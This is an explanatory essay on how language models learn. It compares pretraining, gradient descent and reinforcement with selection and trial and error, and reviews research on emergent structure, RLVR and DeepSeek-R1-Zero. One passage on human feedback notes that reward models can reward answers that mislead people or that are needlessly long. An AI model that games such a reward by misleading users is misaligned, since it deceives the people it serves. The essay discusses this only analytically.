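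The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if both allowed the same next moves. In another test, a network that had to reconstruct the board often produced one with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. It had recovered "enough of" the board to do the task it was trained on.

This result and the probes' 99.6% accuracy in reading squares can both be true. If errors on different squares were independent, 99.6% accuracy on each of 64 squares would still leave at least one mistake on nearly a quarter of boards. The tests also differ, since probes and interventions show what a network uses for its original task, while Vafa and colleagues tested what it relies on when it learns a new one.

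These networks were small and each learned from one narrow kind of data, so the results do not settle what a large language model learns from varied text. But they do undermine the common inference that a model that predicts data accurately must know what produced it. The objective rewards a representation only as far as it improves predictions. Likewise, the communicating networks that used their signals for random noise had learned only a difference that was sufficient for the game.

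### Attention to grammar

Predicting a word often depends on how the other words in a sentence fit together. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Some attention heads learn to give a high weight to grammatically connected words, even though ordinary text does not label these connections. One head might link verbs to their objects, and another nouns to their adjectives.

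Chen and colleagues followed this structure through the training of BERT, an older language model. BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides rather than to predict the next token, but its objective does not include grammar either. The researchers measured the structure by how often the attention weights picked out the right grammatical connection. They measured ability with pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, by counting how often BERT assigned the grammatical one the higher probability, where guessing would get half of the pairs right.

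The attention structure appeared abruptly during a steep drop in the prediction error. Grammatical ability improved sharply soon afterwards. This order suggests that the structure helps to produce the ability, but a third factor could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the objective during training. They added a term that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words, and compared the models after 100,000 steps:

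| Attention to connected words | Prediction error | Correct on grammar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, the model's grammatical ability never rose abruptly. They conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but their results support a weaker claim, because a model without it still got 67% right, well above chance. That model must have had another way to handle many of the sentences. Besides removing a representation of grammar, the penalty used to suppress the structure may have made it harder for the model to get any information from the words most relevant to the one it had to predict.

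Rewarding the structure left the grammar score unchanged and made the predictions much worse. Suppressing it briefly helped slightly, but the benefit disappeared with longer training. Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between the structure and another useful strategy, which the models developed at about 6,000 steps when the structure was suppressed. If the suppression ended before then, the models still developed the attention structure, and did so even faster. If it lasted much longer, the structure never properly appeared. Early habits can therefore prevent later ones from forming in gradient descent, as they can in urn learners, even though the two learn differently.

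Nobody specified the grammatical ability or the representation. But the people who wrote the text followed the rules of English, so the structure was already in the data, just as sums are in a language model's training text.

### States that a model can put into words

Newer research looks for structure in much larger models. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported a special set of internal states in Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory about the human brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that most of what the brain does is hidden from us, but we can describe some of it, control it and use it to reason deliberately. In the theory, a global workspace makes this small part of the brain's information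 available to many other processes.

To find something similar in a language model, the researchers used the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here record how much each output would change if an activation changed slightly. The lens uses these slopes to find out what an activation does, rather than to change the weights as gradient descent does. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize". MindBlog reports that the resulting set of states, the "J-space", had all five properties the researchers looked for. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who work on the theory, adds that these states occur in a band of layers in the middle of the network.

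The lens selects states by their effect on what the model writes, so it is unsurprising that the model can put them into words. The more important claim is that the same states also serve reasoning and other flexible uses, while most of the processing happens elsewhere. If this division holds up, it is a form of organisation that next-token prediction does not require, on a much larger scale than a pair of attention heads. Its origin is harder to trace than that of an induction head, because Claude learned from text in which people constantly describe their own thoughts and was trained further after pretraining, and either could have helped to produce the division.

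## Is training a language model the same process as trial and error?

Gradient descent on text and reinforcement in an urn can both produce structure that nobody specified, but different processes can have similar results. To test the generality claim, we have to compare how each changes a system from one step to the next. When a learner is rewarded for its acts, one version of gradient learning matches the replicator equation exactly.

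### From rewards to the replicator equation

Suppose a learner has an adjustable score for each of several acts. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by making each act's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of act *a*, *r*(*a*) its reward and *r̄* the average reward, which counts each act in proportion to its probability. When the scores change, softmax changes the probabilities as follows:

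rate of change of *p*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) × (rate of change of *a*'s score − average rate of change of all scores)

If each score rises at a rate equal to the act's reward, this becomes

d*p*(*a*)/d*t* = *p*(*a*) × [*r*(*a*) − *r̄*]

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares and rewards in place of payoffs.

Raising each score in this way is called the natural policy gradient. Any gradient method steps in the direction that improves the objective most for a step of a given size, so the direction depends on how we measure size. The ordinary gradient uses the change in the scores, while the natural gradient uses the change in the probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives the calculation. The ordinary slope of the average reward with respect to each score is *p*(*a*)[*r*(*a*) − *r̄*]. Measuring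 size by the change in the probabilities turns this into *r*(*a*) plus a constant that is the same for every act and has no effect on the probabilities.

A learner that follows the ordinary gradient therefore has an extra factor of *p*(*a*) in its scores. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, give the resulting rule:

d*p*(*a*)/d*t* = *p*(*a*) × {*p*(*a*)[*r*(*a*) − *r̄*] − the sum of *p*(*b*)²[*r*(*b*) − *r̄*] over all acts *b*}

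The difference can be large. In this example, the average reward is 0.66:

| Act | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, natural gradient | Rate of change, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | +0.034 | −0.001 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.098 | +0.037 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.132 | −0.036 |

Act A has the highest reward, yet under the ordinary gradient it becomes slightly less likely. Its score rises, but B's score rises almost three times as fast because B is already common. This could not happen under the replicator equation, where every act with an above-average reward becomes more likely. Under the ordinary gradient, A starts to become more likely once C is rare, and in the long run both rules concentrate the probability on the best act. If two acts are equally good, the replicator equation preserves the ratio of their probabilities, while the ordinary gradient shifts it towards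 whichever is already more likely.

Hennes and colleagues show the practical effect in a coin-matching game. The learner wins 1 if its choice of heads or tails matches its opponent's and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always playing tails would earn an average of 0.2 per round. A learner that follows a step-by-step version of the replicator equation earns less in total than always playing tails would, by an amount that hardly depends on the length of the game. With the ordinary gradient, the shortfall grows as the game gets longer, because the learner hardly ever plays tails by the time the opponent switches, and the extra factor keeps the score for tails from recovering quickly.

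These equations assume that the learner knows the reward for every act, but in trial and error it sees only the reward for the act it tries. Averaged over many tries, REINFORCE, the trial-and-error method from the communication games, follows the ordinary gradient, so it behaves like a distorted form of selection in a population. The exact match with the replicator equation also requires that each act's score can change without affecting the others. A neural network doesn't meet this requirement because its acts share weights.

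### Correction without a trial

In pretraining, the text supplies the right token, so the model is not rewarded for an act. Suppose a text contains "412 + 365 = 777" and, for simplicity, a language model has only three possible tokens for the answer. It gives 777 a probability of 0.1, 767 a probability of 0.7 and 877 a probability of 0.2. If *p* is the probability of a token, the slope of the prediction error with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1 for the right token and *p* for every other token. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of 777 by 0.9 times the step size and lowers the scores of 767 and 877 by 0.7 and 0.2 times the step size. Backpropagation then computes how to change the weights to move the scores in these directions.

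The model never chooses a token. The text supplies both the right answer and the tokens before it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Assigning the three probabilities is not a trial, although they could be called a guess that the text corrects. Similarly, a forecaster who gives rain a 10% chance has not tried anything, even if it then rains.

Now suppose the model learns the same sum by REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for the right token and 0 for any other. It draws 777 only one time in ten. When it does, the scores change by the same amounts as in pretraining: +0.9, −0.7 and −0.2 times the step size. The other nine times, nothing changes, so on average the scores move in the same direction as in pretraining but at a tenth of the speed. If the right token had a probability of one in a million, the model would need a million tries on average to get its first success,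 while pretraining would raise that token's probability from the first example.

Selection and correction differ mainly in the information they use. Selection works on variants the system has already produced and uses only information about how well they did, while correction uses information about what the right answer was. A system can therefore learn an answer through correction that it has never produced.

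Pretraining and trial and error also lead to different results when a text could continue in more than one way. Suppose people follow a certain phrase with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. A learner that gets one point for each match averages 0.6 points by choosing "tea" and 0.4 by choosing "coffee", so it ends up always choosing "tea". In pretraining, the error is lowest when the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, so the model preserves the variety in the text.

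Trial and error can also work on a network's weights instead of its actions. Watson, Mills and colleagues (*Evolutionary Connectionism*, 2015) describe a very simple version that changes connections at random and keeps the changes that improve the output. They point out that calculated corrections improve the output in the same direction, at least if each change affects only one connection. But testing a billion weights one at a time takes at least a billion tests, while backpropagation needs only one backward pass.

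### Where chance comes in

Pretraining involves some randomness. Engineers start the weights at random values, because units that began with identical connections would receive the same corrections and remain identical. The random start breaks this symmetry, much as random draws do in the urns. Engineers also usually shuffle the text and use a small batch of it for each step. The slope for one batch differs somewhat from the slope for the whole text, so the order of the data affects the path the weights take.

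This randomness can affect what a network learns, such as which rotation frequencies it uses for addition. But in ordinary pretraining, nothing compares the alternatives and keeps the better one. Training applies the step calculated from each batch and doesn't undo it if the network's predictions get worse elsewhere. Given the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, training would follow the same path each time. If engineers trained a hundred networks from different starting points and kept the best, they would be selecting among whole networks, which would not explain how any one of them learned to add.

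A defender of the generality claim could reply that gradient descent is a limiting case of selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, develops this idea with a formula that covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and most methods for training neural networks:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is usually the slope of performance, and the metric determines how far a given slope moves the system. Bias includes momentum carried over from earlier steps, and noise is random variation that averages to zero.

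In natural selection, the metric is the variance of a trait in the population. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and a relative fitness of 0.9, and the other half has a trait value of 3 and a relative fitness of 1.1. Fitness rises by 0.1 per unit of the trait, and the variance is 1, so selection moves the mean by their product, 0.1, from 2 to 2.1. As the differences between individuals shrink, the slope of fitness across the population approaches the slope at a single point, which is the gradient.

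Gradient descent with a slope of 0.1 and a step size of 1 would also move a single value from 2 to 2.1. But if every individual had the value 2, the variance would be zero and selection would change nothing. Gradient descent would still work because the engineer sets the step size, so it doesn't depend on differences between variants. The formula covers both processes because the same term can stand for either the variance or the step size, which are very different quantities.

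Frank calls his law a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, and "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". He defines fitness by how much the frequency of each type actually changes. If we call each share's growth rate its fitness, the replicator equation also fits any smooth change in a set of nonzero shares. It explains a change only when something other than that change, such as the rules of a game, determines fitness.

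### Selection as Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating revises beliefs based on evidence. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and then sees it land heads. The probability of heads is 1/2 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin, so the average is 3/4. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each kind of coin by the probability of heads for that coin, then divides by this average. The probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/3, and the probability that it has two heads rises to 2/3.

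A population with two equally common types changes in the same way if one type leaves half an offspring on average and the other leaves one. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the two processes term by term:

| Bayesian updating | Selection |
|---|---|
| Beliefs before the evidence | Shares of each type in the population |
| Probability of the evidence under each hypothesis | Fitness of each type |
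| Average probability of the evidence | Average fitness |
| Beliefs after the evidence | Shares in the next generation |

Bayesian updating is formally a special case of selection. In selection generally, a type's fitness can depend on the make-up of the whole population. In Lewis's game, for example, a sender's payoff depends on how many receivers read the signals her way. Bayesian updating has no such dependence, since the chance that a fair coin lands heads is the same however many people believe it is fair.

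Harper also notes that in information geometry, the mathematics behind the natural gradient, the replicator equation is itself called the "natural gradient". This explains why the same equation appears in biology, inference and reinforcement learning. But he treats the well-known theorems that follow from this geometry as mathematical facts that happen to model evolution, not as facts about natural selection.

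Bayesian updating corresponds to the retention of successful variants in trial and error, but it doesn't explain where new variants come from. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found the same match between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation, and compared Bayesian updating to natural selection "without variation". A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the evidence, just as the replicator equation can't introduce a missing strategy. *Bayes and Darwin* extends the parallel to populations in which chance matters, matching a standard model of such populations with particle filters, which approximate Bayesian updating with a limited sample of hypotheses.

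The Bayesian reading has a further restriction if we treat strategies as hypotheses about an opponent. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, ask when a strategy's ordinary payoffs can serve as the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the opponent's actions. This is impossible if one strategy has a higher payoff than another whatever the opponent does. The strategy with the higher payoffs would have to give every action a higher probability than the other does, but both sets of probabilities must add up to 1.

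Even without such dominance, the reading can fail. In Lewis's game, it works if the sender can choose only between the two rules that use the state. It fails, by the criterion that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove, if she can also choose "always A", although none of the three rules dominates another. The replicator equation describes how populations arrive at a code in both versions of the game, but we can read it as this kind of inference only in the first.

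Pretraining is even further from this picture. A Bayesian learner shifts probability among many hypotheses, while pretraining adjusts a single set of weights.

### What evolution and learning share

Biologists have also used ideas about learning to explain evolution. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue that results linking the two fields might help explain, among other things, how populations become better at evolving. They present this as an opinion supported by formal results.

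Simple optimisation adjusts a solution directly, while learning adjusts a model that can produce many solutions. Watson and colleagues describe a possible mechanism in which the connections between an organism's genes act as such a model. If selection often favours two genes being active together, it also favours changes that strengthen the connection between them, which makes them more likely to be active together in future. A network of these connections can come to reflect the structure of past successes and produce new combinations with the same structure.

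If this is right, a system can learn to generalise whether its changes come from random variation or from calculation, as long as they affect connections that many outputs share. The urn learners can't generalise because they keep a separate record for each situation, not because they learn by trial and error. Shared connections are a feature of the learner that has the same effect under both processes, so they support the generality claim better than a shared equation does.

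A result about one process doesn't necessarily apply to the other. The proof that urn learners reach a code with probability one depends on how they put balls in their urns, and we can't use it to predict whether a language model will learn to add numbers. To apply a theorem to a new case, we would have to show that its assumptions hold there.

### From pretraining to human feedback

Even if the learning processes were identical, they would be working towards different objectives. Galke and Raviv compare the pressures on communicating networks with those on language models:

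| Pressure | Communicating networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| To communicate successfully | Main training objective | Absent until training with human feedback |
| To use a code that is easy to learn | Researchers can add it by resetting agents | Networks tend to find the simplest solution first |
| To save effort | Researchers can add it by penalising long messages | Length follows the training data and human feedback |
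| To cope with limited memory | Absent, because networks can memorise unstructured codes | Very large capacity, but a limit on how much text the model can process at once |
| To use the same system for producing and understanding messages | Researchers can add it by linking senders and receivers | Built into the design |

The first row matters most for the generality claim. Pretraining has no receiver, and its objective would be the same if nobody ever read the model's output.

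As Galke and Raviv explain, the next stage is usually fine-tuning on instructions and answers written by people. The model is typically still trained to predict the next token, so this stage is also correction. It learns from example conversations without taking part in any.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, is trial and error in the strict sense, because the model's answers vary at random and their success determines what training reinforces. People rate different answers from the model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to estimate their ratings. The language model then produces new answers, and training makes those with higher estimated ratings more likely. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, fits the definition equally well.

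Galke and Raviv are somewhat generous in describing human feedback as the stage that optimises language models for successful communication. In Lewis's game, the payoff depends on whether the receiver's act fits the state, while the reward model estimates how much people will like an answer, and people can prefer an answer that misleads them. Galke and Raviv also report that raters tend to judge longer answers more helpful, which pushes the model towards longer answers whether or not the reader needs them.

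Pretraining and fine-tuning on written answers are therefore like trial and error only by analogy. They belong to adaptive dynamics only if we stretch "more frequent behaviour" to include a higher probability for tokens that the model has never produced. Yet the text itself has a history of trial and error, because its writers used a language that earlier speakers had shaped by trying to make themselves understood. Pretraining passes on the results of that process without repeating it. Those results also affect later reinforcement, because the model draws the answers it tries from probabilities shaped by its earlier training.

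## Does reinforcement create new abilities or select existing ones?

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Reinforcement starts from the outputs that pretraining has made likely, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about how far beyond them it can go. If reinforcement only makes a model give its better answers more often, then most of the model's abilities come from pretraining, and trial and error contributes less than the sufficiency claim implies.

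### Learning from answers that a program can check

The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model gets a problem and writes several solutions, drawing each token at random from its probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs tests on code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the higher-scoring solutions more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions or judge the intermediate steps.

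A common training rule, GRPO (short for Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a problem and 4 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

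Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a solution that the model never samples. If the model has a 1% chance of sampling a correct solution, a group of 16 samples contains at least one about 15% of the time. If the chance is one in 100,000, only about one group in 6,250 does. Pretraining doesn't have this limit, because the text supplies the right token.

Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a base model because a model with random weights would practically never earn a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with systems that learned the board game Go from scratch. A Go player chooses among at most 361 moves, and every game has a winner, so even random play earns some rewards. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of just 20 tokens, and almost all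 of them are nonsense.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement cannot improve a base model that never finds a correct solution. This is true of a model that fails on every problem. If a model solves some problems, training can directly reward only those successes, but the resulting changes to its weights also affect what it writes about the problems it has not solved.

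### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of this method is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Developers usually trained a base model on written solutions before they used reinforcement, but DeepSeek applied reinforcement directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to this format.

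DeepSeek tracked its model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students. In the original preprint, the average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The revised preprint and the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), give a final score of 77.9%. The original preprint and the *Nature* version both report 86.7% when the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

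The solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution, the model broke off a calculation, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, but its use rose sharply after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues treat this as a distinct change in how the model reasons. But at about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution, and both the length and the score jumped. The higher limit may explain part of the change.

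During reinforcement, nobody showed the model how to check its work, but it could have learned this in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining text included a great deal of worked reasoning, and some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out borrowing from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version of the model trained to follow instructions. The method can evidently work without text from other reasoning models, but this base model had still learned from human mathematics.

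The results of reinforcement depended heavily on the base model. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-Math-7B also improved with only 7 billion parameters. Its specialisation in mathematics probably helped. Liu and colleagues likewise found that extra pretraining on mathematics raised the level a 3-billion-parameter model could reach through reinforcement.

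### Self-correction before reinforcement

Liu and colleagues also gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base. Before any reinforcement, its solutions already contained phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek-R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but a model can write "wait" without having found a mistake, and the solutions containing these phrases were not necessarily more accurate.

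Liu and colleagues suspect that solutions grow longer partly because GRPO divides the effect of each solution by its length, which discourages long mistakes less than short ones. A wrong solution with an advantage of −0.58 lowers the score of each token by an amount proportional to 0.0058 if it has 100 tokens, but 0.00058 if it has 1,000. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong solutions stopped growing longer and the model reasoned roughly as well as it had with standard GRPO.

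Given these results, the longer solutions and the "aha moment" are poor evidence of a new ability. The results don't explain the rise in the AIME score, which could still come from better reasoning or from more often giving correct solutions that the base model could already produce.

### Giving the base model more attempts

To separate these possibilities, Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

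pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. This chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is called pass@*k*. Researchers don't know the model's true success rate, so they estimate pass@*k* by drawing *n* solutions, counting the correct ones and calculating how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them. For example, if 1 of 10 solutions is correct, half of all selections of 5 include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

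A model can do better than another at one attempt and worse at many. Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement changes the chances as follows:

| | Base model | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on problem 1, per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance on problem 2, per attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 55% |

The reinforced model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But with 100 attempts, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the reinforced model usually solves only the first.

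Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. One experiment used 821 difficult mathematics problems that the model had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve at all. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 at least once, and its reinforced version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the reinforced model failed to solve four that its starting model could solve, and solved one that its starting model could not. They conclude that reinforcement makes a model more efficient at finding correct solutions but keeps it within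 the limits of the base model.

The base model could have guessed some of its correct answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. Of six such problems that the base model had answered and they could judge clearly, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

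Base models do not always overtake trained models when both are given many attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared six training rules on the 821 problems, three finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts, and all six did on an easier set. In the 450-step experiment, the base model's lead was less than one point after 150 steps and widened as training continued. The main effect of training might therefore be a gradual loss of variety rather than a fixed limit.

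Unlike reinforcement, distillation (training on another model's solutions) raised results above the base model's at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. In DeepSeek's tests, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement but 72.6% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Distillation corrects the model instead of relying on trial and error, so the model can learn to write solutions that it would never have sampled.

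### Improvement from random rewards

Shao and others reported in 2025 that even random rewards improved some models, mainly those in the Qwen family. A random reward contains no information about which solution is right, so these models can't have learned any mathematics from it. The training must have brought out something they could already do.

Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can improve enormously just by getting used to the format of its instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0% when DeepSeek's formatting instructions were added. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's developers had included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, which would explain why it does best with no instructions.

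Random rewards are a useful control. If a model improves by 20 points with correct rewards and by 15 with random ones, only the 5-point difference is evidence that it learned from being rewarded for correct answers. Even if random rewards work nearly as well for some models, correct rewards may still matter for others.

### Problems that the base model missed

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the reinforced models they tested had not trained for long enough. ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), a 2025 project, trained a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and its developers reported solutions that the base model could not find even with many attempts. More steps alone can't be the answer, because longer training made pass@256 worse in the experiment with 450 steps. Yue and colleagues had left open whether larger-scale reinforcement would overtake the base model.

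Later results suggest that training enables a model to solve some new problems but makes it lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. A noticeable share of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve new problems.

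A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of one in 1,000, it would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so the base model would probably solve some of these problems in another 256 attempts. A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it compares results on whole tests. When training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training also reinforces answers to problems the model already solves, which may be why its answers become less varied.

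*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could solve problems it couldn't solve before without learning any new kind of step. The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If it made 256 attempts, all of them would almost certainly fail, so training would have nothing to reward. But it completes a five-step solution about a third of the time, and can learn from those successes. If this practice raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the 50-step solution about once in 13 attempts.

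This also shows why the need to sample a success is less restrictive than it sounds: the model can succeed on easier problems, provided that they involve the same steps as the hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. A curriculum does this by changing which attempts have a chance of success, whereas a sender in a signalling game that can invent new signals escapes old habits by trying a wider range of signals.

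*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looks for new abilities inside the network. It tracks features, patterns in the network's activations that researchers can often interpret, and scores how closely each one is connected with reasoning. Many of the features that reinforcement strengthened were already present in the base model. But 13 had scores indistinguishable from zero at the start and clearly positive at the end, and the paper interprets them as reasoning behaviours that training built from scratch. A feature could also score near zero at the start because it was present but too weak to detect, or because the network was using it for something else.

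*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found, by contrast, that reinforcement changed the probabilities of the network's final output but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two results are compatible, because reinforcement could leave one kind of representation alone while adding or strengthening others. On present evidence, it mostly strengthens existing components, and the case for entirely new ones rests on a few features.

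### When does a rare success count as an ability?

If someone hits the bullseye with one dart in a hundred and practises until she hits it with nine in ten, we would normally say that she has learned to do it. By this everyday standard, a model whose success rate on a kind of problem rises from 2% to 90% has gained an ability, even if it could have produced every one of its solutions before.

Pass@*k* with a large *k* sets a much weaker standard. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Saying that a base model "could already do it" therefore means little without a limit on the number of attempts. A limit of 256 or 1,024 is reasonable because that many attempts are practical to run, but the exact number is arbitrary.

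It also matters whether anyone can recognise the rare success. A programmer with good tests can run a base model 100 times and keep the one program that passes. Someone who asks an open question has no such test, so one good answer among 99 bad ones is of little use. Reinforcement uses results from a checking program to change the model, so that it succeeds more often even without the checker. This is a real gain, although the solutions may not be new.

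*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers distinguish between preserving rare but useful solutions, making fairly dependable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones. Neither a single reward for correct answers nor a single score separates the three. The paper tested a training method that protects the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage came from not losing that ability.

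The two agents in Lewis's game would also fail a very strict test of novelty. Before any learning, they have a one in sixteen chance of following the code "A for state 1, B for state 2" through one round in each state. Reinforcement makes this pattern reliable, but it was possible from the start. Still, it would be odd to say that the agents already had the code, because they were just as likely to follow the opposite one. A base model's probabilities, by contrast, are far from even. The chance of drawing a particular 20-token text at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If pretraining raises the probability of that text to 2% and reinforcement then raises it to 90%, pretraining is responsible for nearly all of the search, and reinforcement makes the result dependable.

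The ability to combine familiar steps has a better claim to be new. Long multiplication uses only single-digit multiplication and addition, but when a child who knows both learns it, we count it as a new skill because the child could not do it before. Similarly, suppose a model learns to complete 50-step solutions after previously succeeding once in 70,000 attempts. It uses the same steps as before, but it can now solve problems that it could not have solved in any practical number of attempts.

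## Could the new abilities have been predicted?

A model that becomes slightly more reliable at each step of a long solution can go from almost never finishing to finishing regularly. The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

The jumps are puzzling because the prediction error itself falls so regularly. Researchers describe its fall with scaling laws, usually in this form:

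error = *F* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *F* is the error that remains however large both become. If *a* is 0.3, for example, each doubling of the parameters cuts the second term by about 19%. Researchers estimate *F* and the other constants from smaller models, so developers can forecast a large model's error before training it.

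Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that developers cannot tell from such a forecast what the model will be able to do, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. They gave the example of three-digit addition, where the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose from under 1% to 8% and then to 80% as the models grew.

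*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases and gave emergent abilities their usual definition. One case shows how misleading results from smaller models can be. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters. Size is not the only factor, though. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed close to it, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

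### All-or-nothing scores

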